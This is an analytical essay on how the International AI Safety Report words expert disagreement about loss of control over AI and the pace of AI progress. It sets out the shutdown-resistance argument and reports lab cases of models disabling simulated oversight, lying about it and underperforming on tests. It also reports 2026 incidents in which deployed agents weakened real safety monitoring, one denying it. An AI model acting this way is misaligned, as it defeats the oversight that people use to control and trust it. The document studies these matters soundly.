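# How the International AI Safety Report words unresolved expert disagreement

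## What the report is and who decides its wording

The *International AI Safety Report* is a scientific assessment, written for policymakers, of general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner. The current edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), synthesizes existing research on what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks. Researchers have not yet settled many of these questions, so the writers have to describe open disputes. The meaning of a phrase like "some experts" in those descriptions depends partly on who drafted it and who had the power to change it.

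### Mandate and editions

The series goes back to the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the Chair's statement from the summit, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries present agreed to support an independent international study of the most advanced AI models. The UK commissioned Bengio to lead it and promised to provide the secretariat. His team was to summarise the best existing research and identify where more was needed, without making policy or regulatory recommendations.

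An interim report came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Two shorter "Key Updates" followed in October and November 2025. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) page, revised on 1 June 2026, still lists only two Key Updates, and no later one appears to have come out by December 2026.

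When Bengio, Clare and Prunkl published the first Key Update, they explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the updates were needed because yearly reports had proved too slow. The first edition's writers, for example, stopped work on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3, before the report came out. Bengio (2025) had to add a note at the front of *International AI Safety Report*, because the model had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. The second edition draws on evidence from before December 2025. Its descriptions of what experts believe are therefore about a year old now, and a group of experts it describes may since have shrunk or changed its view.

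### General-purpose AI, loss of control and open-weight models

Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI to include chatbots, image and video generators, robotics models and AI agents, which are systems that act in the world with limited human oversight. They also include models that predict the structure of biological molecules, such as AlphaFold 3, because researchers can adapt them to many tasks. In the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) warned against confusing general-purpose AI with "artificial general intelligence", a possible future system that would match or surpass people at all or almost all cognitive tasks, and called general-purpose AI a much weaker concept. General-purpose AI already exists, and much of the disagreement is about what future versions will be able to do.

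"Loss of control" refers to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. By this definition, if an agent ignores an instruction and its operator then switches it off, that is only a malfunction. The wording has changed between editions. The interim report described scenarios in which society could no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even once it was clear that they were causing harm. The summary of the second edition leaves harm out of the definition and requires only that there be no clear path back to control. Experts may therefore not have been answering quite the same question in each edition.

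An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are numbers, adjusted during training, that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement. The developer cannot recall it, and other people can remove its safeguards more easily than if it had stayed on the developer's servers. The interim report used the looser term "open-source" and explicitly left aside the advantages and disadvantages of such models. The 2025 edition was the first to discuss them in full.

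### How a sentence gets into the text

A team of more than 30 people drafts the report. The writers work under three chapter leads, who work under two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl for the second edition), who work under the Chair. Outside specialists read early drafts of the parts they know about. The team then combines the parts into one draft, which goes to a much wider set of reviewers.

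The most prominent of these are the members of the Expert Advisory Panel. According to the abstract of Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated them. The United States nominated a member for the first edition but is not listed for the second. Twenty-four senior advisers also read the draft, among them the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Arvind Narayanan and Stuart Russell.

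Civil society organisations and 18 companies also comment. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all build the systems being assessed. Bengio had excluded the private sector from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, though he noted that companies were responsible for much of the relevant research. He invited them to submit evidence for the next round.

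The writers, the leads and the Chair consider all these comments and incorporate them "where appropriate". The people who wrote the draft decide what is appropriate, without a vote.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (February 2024), a short set of principles and procedures, sets out the formal rules. It gives the Chair final authority over the report's scope, the membership of the writing group, and the content, "including wording in the final version". The panel advises, and should meet at least twice during the making of each report. The Chair and secretariat should try to bring the panel's members to a consensus, but the Chair decides if they fail.

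Governments do not approve the text at any stage of the procedure, either line by line or as a whole, although the UK government said when it announced the principles that they took inspiration from practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments do nominate the report's panel, and their ministers write forewords, but the contributors' page in the second edition describes the panel's contribution as technical feedback only and adds that the panel endorses no particular policy or regulatory approach.

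The 2024 procedures cover only the interim report and the first full edition. They call for a review before any further report, and no revised version seems to be public. There are decent reasons to think the same arrangement applied to the second edition. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice, last updated in July 2025 while that edition was in preparation, still cited the same document as the basis of the panel's work. The second edition also describes a matching arrangement, in which the Chair has ultimate responsibility and the writing team under him "jointly had full discretion" over the content. Joint discretion is different from a final say, but under the 2024 rules, at least, the Chair's decision would prevail.

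Under the same rules, the writers should state clearly where experts agree. They should also acknowledge where and why experts in the wider community disagree, and present the debate objectively. Explaining why is the harder task. The interim report did this in at least one important place, where Bengio and his contributors traced differing views of AI risk to differing expectations about what steps society will take to limit the risks, how well those steps will work, and how fast capabilities will advance. That passage shows readers what would have to be true for each side to be right. However, the rules don't require the writers to name the people on each side or estimate how many there are, which partly explains why the report so often calls them just "some" and "others".

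The ban on policy recommendations also affects the wording. It dates from Bletchley, and the 2024 principles and the second edition both repeat it. The writers can describe what a measure might achieve and where it falls short, but they cannot conclude that a government should adopt it. Because of this rule, a passage that lists the benefits and drawbacks of a contested policy without reaching a conclusion does not necessarily mean that the writers found the two sides equally strong.

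### Whose views the text represents

Under the 2024 rules, panel members who still objected to a near-final draft could have their differing views noted in footnotes or an appendix. The interim report has a page for such views, and one member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, used it. He wrote that the general tone was excessively negative and that the language could suggest the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken the report's effect on policymakers. In a second note he asked for coverage of generative AI's effects on education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and called the absence of human rights assessments a significant omission.

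These are the only dissents in the series that a reader can confidently attribute by name. The contents lists of the 2025 and 2026 editions show no such page. It is unclear from the editions whether no member had a remaining objection or some did and chose not to publish it. In the second edition, readers learn of disagreement through the writers' descriptions of other people's views.

The disclaimer at the front further separates the text from the contributors' own views. In 2024 and 2025 it stated that the report "does not represent the views of" the Chair, any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or any supporting government. In 2026 the wording became "does not necessarily represent", which is a little weaker because it allows that some contributors may agree with all of it. Under either wording, a flat statement in the report, meaning a claim with no attribution and no hedge,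 is one that the writers and the Chair judged the evidence to support after hearing objections. The more than 100 experts who contributed to the second edition did not necessarily all endorse each such statement. The phrase "some experts" may refer only to people outside the list of contributors, since the 2024 principles concern disagreement in the wider expert community.

The contributors admit that they disagree. In the 2025 edition they wrote, in the first person plural, that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about capabilities, risks and ways to reduce those risks. The wording is milder in the second edition's introduction, where contributors "differ on some points" but share a belief in the value of open scientific discussion of AI.

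The softer wording of the 2026 report is poor evidence that the experts have moved closer together. The interim report, the first in the series, had the strong sentence in its summary and conclusion, but it also had an early form of the mild one, about individual views that "sometimes differ", in its introduction. None of the three texts gives the number of disputed questions. The second edition also covers fewer topics than the first, which would leave less to disagree about even if nobody had changed their mind.

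### The evidence dilemma

The narrower scope follows from the "evidence dilemma", an idea that Bengio and colleagues put at the centre of the second edition. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive data may expose society to serious damage.

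Companies also have to act on uncertain evidence. In 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, though the developers had not shown that the models would do so.

The writers reason that the dilemma is most acute, and an assessment most useful, where scientific understanding is most limited. They therefore focus on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and within those on the issues that remain particularly uncertain. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, but the second edition leaves such matters to other assessments, including the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

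The interim report called at least one of the dropped topics, bias in AI systems, a well-evidenced problem. An edition that leaves out such topics and focuses on open questions will contain a lot of hedging and reported disagreement, so the amount of either is a poor guide to how divided AI researchers are in general.

The evidence for the remaining risks is also uneven. The writers say there is now robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. They rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis for risks that depend on future capabilities. Economists can check at least part of their dispute about jobs against employment data as it comes in, while researchers who disagree about losing control of AI systems are arguing largely about systems that did not exist when the edition was written. The writers can nonetheless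 describe both disputes in nearly the same words.

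## Loss of control: a two-camp sentence and the sources behind it

Section 2.2.2 of the second edition, on loss of control, contains a two-camp sentence, a statement that attributes opposed views to two groups. Bengio and colleagues first write that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and how severe it might be. "Some believe that outcomes as extreme as the extinction of humanity are plausible", they continue. "Others think that such catastrophic outcomes are implausible", either because AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour and stop it. They cite six sources for the first view and four for the second. The executive summary does not mention the dispute.

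### What the experts disagree about

The two-camp sentence mixes at least three questions, including whether AI systems will ever operate outside anyone's control and how bad that would be. An expert might think it fairly likely that people will permanently lose control of some AI systems, with enormous harm, and still regard human extinction as far-fetched. The sentence leaves out this view because it divides experts only by what they think of the most extreme outcomes.

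The International AI Safety Report says that experts do not agree on the combination or level of capabilities an AI system would need for a loss of control. It does not describe the competing positions or cite anyone who holds one. It then lists seven relevant capabilities, including deception, persuasion and autonomous replication (the ability of a system to create and maintain copies of itself), so the dispute seems to be mostly about how much of each a system would need.

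The summary box at the head of the section describes the two camps differently. In the box, some experts consider loss of control scenarios implausible, while others view them as "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" because of their potential severity. The subject is now loss of control in general, and the two views no longer exclude each other. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably hold both. The concerned experts' claim is fairly modest in the box and much more dramatic in the body.

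### Where the writers think the split comes from

According to the box, disagreement about the risk stems from disagreements about future capabilities, "behavioural propensities" and how people will deploy AI. These correspond to three conditions that the writers think must all hold for loss of control to occur. AI systems must have capabilities that could undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use those capabilities that way, and people must deploy the systems where they have the access and opportunity to do harm.

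If all three conditions are necessary, the overall probability is a product:

P(loss of control) = P(capability) × P(propensity, given capability) × P(opportunity, given both)

The writers don't do this calculation, but it helps explain why experts disagree so much. Suppose one expert gives each of the three factors a probability of 0.9, another 0.5 and another 0.2. Multiplying them gives overall estimates of about 73%, 12.5% and 0.8%. Fairly ordinary disagreements about each factor can therefore produce conclusions that look like opposed worldviews. A sceptic also has to reject only one factor to reach a low estimate.

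This is a better account of the dispute than "some" and "others" alone would give, and it partly meets the 2024 rule that the writers should acknowledge why experts disagree. But the writers cite no source for it and don't fully apply it to the sceptics. The two reasons they give for the sceptical view concern capabilities and monitoring, not propensity. Many sceptics think the argument fails on propensity, because they expect advanced AI to remain a tool with no drives of its own.

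The rest of the section covers the three conditions in turn. They form a framework for working out how loss of control could happen, so the section's organisation follows the concerned camp. But much of the evidence reported there favours the sceptics. For example, agents lost track of long tasks, and models failed at key steps of self-replication.

### The sources for "plausible"

The most prominent of the six references is *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), an article in *Science* by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues. They warned that rising capabilities and autonomy could lead to, among other things, an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. Bengio chairs the report, and four of its senior advisers also co-wrote the article: Hinton, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Russell also co-wrote another of the six references, a taxonomy of societal-scale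 risks. So "some" in this passage includes people who worked on the report.

For a step-by-step version of the concerned camp's argument, a reader does better with a paper that the writers cite for the other side. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI system to do, so its goal may differ from the one they intended.
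2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, acquires resources and keeps its goal unchanged. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.
3. AI systems that can improve themselves might become much more capable than people in a short time.
4. When people notice the problem and try to switch the system off or change its goal, it has a reason to resist.
5. If it is by then far more capable than they are, the resistance will probably succeed.

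The argument doesn't require malice or consciousness. Its strongest form also draws on laboratory results that Bengio and colleagues describe. When researchers told a model to achieve a goal "at all costs", it disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. These results give some support to steps 2 and 4 but none to step 3, which is about future systems. A critic can also fairly object that an instruction to succeed at all costs invites the behaviour.

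The RAND Corporation study among the six fits this camp poorly. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team of three started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to disprove it by working out how an AI system might use nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or climate change to kill everyone.

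They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction, even if an AI system could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They considered pathogens a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to total lethality, but the attacker would still have to reach isolated communities. Ordinary carbon emissions would not make the Earth uninhabitable, though a few hundred megatons of certain much stronger greenhouse gases would.

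In every case, the AI system would need an objective to cause extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, and the ability to persuade people to help it, to hide what it was doing, and to keep operating after society had collapsed. Vermeer concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but possible. The team asked only whether an AI system could cause extinction, without considering whether one would ever try or giving a probability.

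So the RAND study supports "plausible" in the sense of "not impossible". It is about the severity of an outcome and has very little to do with the likelihood of losing control. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on such risks, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the analysis underrates what an AI system could do once it had control. Such a system could order some people to kill others, and it could take its time. The objection seems right, and it weakens two of Vermeer's obstacles, the need for human help and the need to find isolated survivors. But it assumes that the AI system has already taken control, which is the main thing the two camps disagree about.

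The other three references are an article by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the possible causes of human extinction, one by Lavazza and Vilaça on what people can learn from the threat, and one by Dung arguing that humans could be disempowered in the near term, which is a different outcome from extinction. The single phrase "some believe" therefore covers a warning about irreversible loss of control, an argument about disempowerment, and a feasibility study by people who were initially doubtful.

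### The sources for "implausible"

A bigger problem is that at least two of the four references for the sceptical camp are by people who set out to examine or rebut its views.

The clearest example is *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), which sorts sceptical arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved" and answers them one by one. One common argument is that advanced AI is too far off to worry about. The paper describes this as an illusion and replies that safety research may take even longer than building the AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives Roman Yampolskiy's own estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI as 99%. An official who followed the reference to *AI Risk Skepticism* to learn why some experts are unworried would find a rebuttal of their arguments, co-written by one of the most worried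 people in the field.

Swoboda and colleagues are more neutral, but they too are evaluating other people's arguments. They reconstruct three arguments that critics make in the popular media, and say they are not attributing the premises to any particular person. Co-author Carina Prunkl is a lead writer of the report's second edition, and co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments.

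One of the three is the Distraction Argument, according to which talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harm AI does today. They find its causal claims weak. For instance, investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, but they see no evidence that talk of extinction was the reason, and the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. The argument also doesn't address whether existential risk is plausible, since a real risk can still get too much attention. Another of their reconstructions, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, seems much closer to the report's line about monitoring.

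Of the sources listed, the remaining two come closest to sceptics stating their own view. *Talking Existential Risk into Being*, by Westerstrand and colleagues, critically analyses AI hype as a form of discourse. *AI and the Falling Sky*, by Jecker and colleagues, appeared in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. Both belong to ethics and the study of public debate. They critique how people talk about the danger, while the report attributes to sceptics a technical argument that the danger cannot arise.

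Many well-known sceptics are missing from the four references. There is nothing by Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and who, according to Field, has put the probability of existential catastrophe at effectively zero. Nor is there anything by the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Andrew Ng or Rodney Brooks. The omission of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor is stranger, because Narayanan is a senior adviser to the report and Kapoor is in its writing group. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they made an informed case for the sceptical position, arguing that people can and should stay in control of AI and that this requires no drastic policy or technical breakthrough.

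At least part of this has an innocent explanation. Swoboda and colleagues point out that sceptics have mostly made their case in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces, and that hardly any scholarly publications develop it rigorously. A team that is supposed to synthesise research will have trouble citing an interview. As a result, a count of six references against four is almost no evidence of how many experts are on each side or how good their arguments are.

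A reader who wants the sceptics' best case has to assemble it from quotations in their opponents' papers. Roughly, the case is that loss of control requires many conditions to be met, and people can intervene at each one. Systems will probably fail in small ways before they fail in catastrophic ones, and developers will learn from the small failures; Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote this point from an interview with Rohin Shah, who is himself an AI safety researcher. It may also be impossible to work on the danger in advance, which the computer scientist Michael Littman compared to designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars. The worry about propensity may be misplaced too. Mitchell told an interviewer that she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values.

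The argument about small failures seems the strongest of these, because it gives a reason to expect that people will cope even if AI systems become very capable. But it relies on failures being visible, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, which makes it harder to find a dangerous tendency before release. Littman's comparison is outdated, since researchers now have capable AI agents to experiment on. Mitchell's claim is largely an intuition, though so is some of the reasoning on the other side.

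### The surveys behind "experts disagree"

For the basic claim that experts disagree, the writers cite Field's survey and a much larger one. They give no figures from either.

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. He also invited fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme in which he was a fellow himself. He asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, not to give probabilities. Their answers tended to fall into two clusters, which he calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Among respondents, 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

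These results give some support to the report's explanation of the split, particularly the part about propensities. They also suggest that the camps overlap. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, which would put them in both camps in the report's summary box.

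Field offers another explanation for the disagreement, which the report does not discuss: many sceptics may not know the safety literature. Among respondents who were fairly familiar with the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlations are modest, and the causation could easily run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The sample is also small. The average scores Field prints for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions.

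The larger survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded, about 15% of those contacted. They put different versions of a question about extinction to different random groups to see how much the wording mattered. The journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports the share of respondents who answered 10% or more.

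| Probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from... | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The question about inability to control AI is the one in either survey that is closest to the report's subject. The middle half of the answers covered 29 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents must have answered 29% or more, while half answered 10% or less. These answers look more like a gradual spread than two camps. Even among the 68% of respondents who thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones, almost half gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

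There are good reasons not to rely heavily on these numbers. Extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be the more probable of the two, yet its median estimate was twice as high. The wording evidently affected the answers a good deal. Grace and colleagues also warn that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting.

Critics have also questioned the sample. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that it left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers at University College London instead asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the existential threat was not the main answer. That is compatible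 with a median of 10%, because people can give a serious probability to a distant disaster and still worry more about something more immediate.

The word "plausible" also appears in a 2022 survey of computational linguists that Grace and colleagues mention. In that survey, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey predates ChatGPT, and only 327 people answered out of a target population of over 6,000. Still, it is the closest thing to a count of the report's two camps, with the sceptics in the majority.

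The surveys, then, are more than enough to support the claim that experts disagree. The writers could also have used them to say how far apart the experts are. By September 2026 such figures were reaching the public anyway. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after millions of people learned that leading AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more.

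### From disagreement to "therefore"

After presenting the two camps, Bengio and colleagues conclude that loss of control can "therefore" be understood as a risk of uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity. The claim about likelihood follows reasonably well, because a policymaker who sees qualified people disagree and has no independent way to tell who is right should be uncertain too.

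The second half is more questionable because the passage begins with a disagreement about likelihood and severity, but by the end only the likelihood is uncertain. The section's closing advice to policymakers also refers to a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain", without mentioning severity.

A sceptic could object that the two camps are not treated equally. Someone who thinks AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities is confident that the likelihood of losing control is close to zero. The International AI Safety Report counts her view as part of a general uncertainty about likelihood, but bases the severity of the outcome on the other camp's view. By the same method, any catastrophe that a few experts believe in would become a risk of uncertain likelihood and extreme severity, and a policymaker who multiplied a small probability by an enormous loss would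 always find a reason to act.

The usual reply is that near-certainty is hard to justify when informed people disagree. Suppose a policymaker is 90% confident that the sceptics are right and the probability is zero, and gives 10% to the view that it is one in ten, the median in the survey by Grace and colleagues. Her estimate should then be 1%, and few governments would ignore a 1% chance of permanently losing control of a technology. But the result depends heavily on the concerned side's figure. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100. If that figure replaces one in ten, the policymaker's estimate falls to about 0.04%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because extinction by 2100 is a narrower outcome than permanent disempowerment at any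 date, but the gap shows how much the missing numbers could change her estimate.

The writers can defend their wording on severity more simply, because severity is built into their definition. If regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, the outcome is severe whether or not anyone dies. Both reasons they attribute to the sceptics concern whether loss of control will happen, not how severe it would be. Only the RAND study, cited for the opposite camp, examines how far the damage could go, and it suggests that extinction would be hard to achieve even for an AI system that was trying. "Potentially extreme" is therefore defensible, as long as readers don't take it to mean that extinction is the expected result of losing control.

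### The flat statement about current systems

The report makes one claim about loss of control without attributing it to anyone or hedging it: "Current AI systems do not pose immediate loss of control risks". This makes sense because people in both camps could accept it. The sceptics think the danger will not arise, and most of the others think it has not arisen yet.

This confidence is in some tension with the rest of the section. The section says that experts disagree about what level of capability would be enough, and that models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, so reassuring test results are weaker evidence than they were. Its best answer is that the systems examined fell well short of any reasonable threshold. For instance, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, and agents failed on long tasks.

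That evidence is from 2025. The chart on self-replication shows results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. The same edition reports that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person half an hour, while in late 2026 the best agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Current" in this sentence is therefore best read as "up to December 2025". Journalists have not always read it that way. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cited the report for the claim that "today's systems" could not cause humanity to lose control, then noted that some recent agents had behaved much like the rogue AI that people fear.

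Between June and October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a series of cases in which its agents misbehaved in real use. In some, agents accessed systems without permission. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

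None of this contradicts the flat statement as the writers define its terms. People found out what the agents had done and regained control at a bearable cost, so these were malfunctions. But the description that supports the statement has dated. In the second edition, models disable *simulated* oversight in laboratories, and the writers note that current systems do not consistently show such capabilities in deployment. Agents have now interfered with real monitoring at the company that built them. The word "consistently" may still be accurate, but the description depends on it more than it did in February.

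The incidents count most against the sceptics' premise that monitoring will "identify and prevent" dangerous behaviour. OpenAI identified these cases, which supports part of the premise, but did not prevent them. The incidents are also a selected sample, because the public can only hear about those that somebody noticed.

They are weaker evidence for the concerned camp's premise that AI systems will acquire goals that conflict with their developers' goals. OpenAI said its agents may have been harmlessly over-persistent in their tasks, though it admitted it had no satisfying explanation. But the argument from instrumental convergence never depended on hidden aims. An agent that removes a safeguard because it is in the way of an assigned task is doing roughly what one would expect from step 4 of that argument, on a small scale and without much success.

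The incidents have little bearing on the sceptics' other premise, that AI systems will never develop the capabilities to escape control permanently. Getting into one system or weakening one monitor does not show that an agent could keep operating while people tried to stop it.

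## The pace of progress: scenarios and forecasts in place of camps

Section 1.3 of the second edition covers how capable general-purpose AI might become by 2030. Experts differ widely about this too, but Bengio and colleagues mostly describe four possible futures or quote forecasters' probabilities, and seldom sort the experts into camps. Readers learn more from these scenarios and probabilities than from "some" and "others", and can now compare them with a year of events.

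### Six disagreements

The writers report disagreement on six questions about capability. (They report another about how quickly organisations will put AI to use, which is a separate matter from what AI can do.)

| Question | Reasons given alongside it | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Will inputs such as computing power keep growing exponentially? | For both sides | Two for faster progress; others on bottlenecks later in the section |
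| Can gains in training efficiency last, especially after 2030? | For doubt only | One, on the supply of data |
| Will reasoning skills carry over from mathematics and programming to other subjects? | For neither side | Three company publications, none about the disagreement |
| How far and how soon will AI advance in specialised fields? | For fast progress only | One, on a science test |
| How unpredictable are sudden gains in ability? | For neither side | Some for each side |
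| Will automating AI research greatly speed up progress? | For both sides | Some for each side, plus a survey |

Of the report's passages on the pace of progress, the one on inputs comes closest to describing two camps. It contrasts people who expect training techniques to plateau, or shortages of data and energy to limit progress, with people who expect AI to speed up its own development. It leaves out people who think progress will continue at roughly its present rate.

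In the main text, Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about reasoning skills but don't give either side's reasons. They say that most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, which explains why nobody can settle the question but not why anyone would lean one way. The reasons for both sides are in a technical supplement at the end of the section. Developers can train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, but such problems are scarce in areas like strategic planning. On the other hand, checking an answer may be easier than producing one, so separate models might learn to do the checking.

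The report's reference list includes a paper on sudden gains whose argument the text leaves out. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparent leaps come from the way researchers score a test. Suppose a model gets credit for a sum only if all ten digits are right. If it gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of a correct answer is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises steadily from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9, the score goes from about 3% to 11% to 35%, which looks like a jump. If this argument is right, researchers could forecast many leaps by tracking the smoother quantity. But people who use the model need the whole answer, so its usefulness to them would still jump.

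### What the writers treat as settled

Bengio and colleagues' one flat statement about the future is that exponential growth in the main inputs to AI is "technically feasible" until around 2030. These inputs are computing power ("compute"), data and algorithmic techniques. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the writers say that at this rate it would be roughly 3,000 times larger by 2030. The section's summary box gives 125-fold instead. Five years of fivefold growth would produce the larger number and three years the smaller one, but the writers don't explain the difference.

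The word "technically" limits the claim to chips, electricity and data, and leaves out whether investors will keep paying. The next generation of training runs may cost $1–10 billion each, and the writers call doubt about future investment a major reason why capabilities are hard to foresee. The claim is also only about inputs, so people who expect diminishing returns and people who expect acceleration can both accept it. It is uncontroversial partly because it claims so little, as is the flat statement about loss of control.

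Even so, the claim has narrower support than its wording suggests. Both analyses cited for it come from one research group, Epoch AI. The margin on electricity is also small. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and that the current American build-out can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts.

### Four scenarios without probabilities

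The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, developed the scenarios for 2030 with the report's writing team. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) gives the full version. It attaches a number to each scenario by extrapolating "task length", which is how long a human professional takes to do the software tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

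| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Assumed growth in task length | Task length in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do some hours-long tasks quickly, but unreliably and with much human support | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants for clearly defined digital tasks | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do many month-long digital tasks | A doubling every seven months | 24 days |
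| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | Over a month |

Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, which includes nights and weekends, so "2 days" means 48 hours of work, more than an ordinary working week.

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and give no probabilities, which suggests that they found no evidence strong enough to rule any of them out. They also describe what would have to happen for each scenario to occur. For example, progress might stall if investment fell sharply, or accelerate if AI coding assistants made large contributions to AI research.

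"Plausible" can describe an outcome with a 3% chance or one with a 60% chance, so the word does not imply that each scenario has a 25% chance or the support of a quarter of experts. It covered an equally wide range of probabilities in the sentence about human extinction.

In the OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues asked the experts they consulted what they expected in 2030. The answers matched the slowing and continuing scenarios, though all of these experts thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. The report leaves this out and says only that there is "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely". That is compatible with the OECD finding, but it doesn't tell readers that the two extreme scenarios had less support. The nine experts interviewed included Bengio and Stuart Russell, one of the report's senior advisers, so the OECD paper is not independent confirmation of the report's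 view.

There is a reasonable case for withholding probabilities. The consulted experts had little confidence in their own predictions, and a government that reads "5%" may stop planning for that outcome. The boundaries between the scenarios are also rather arbitrary, as Hobbs and colleagues admit about their assumption that each doubling comes 10% faster in the accelerating scenario. That scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, and in 2034 if each came only 3% faster. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* divides up the future differently, with trajectories in which progress slows, continues or takes off, but none in which it stalls.

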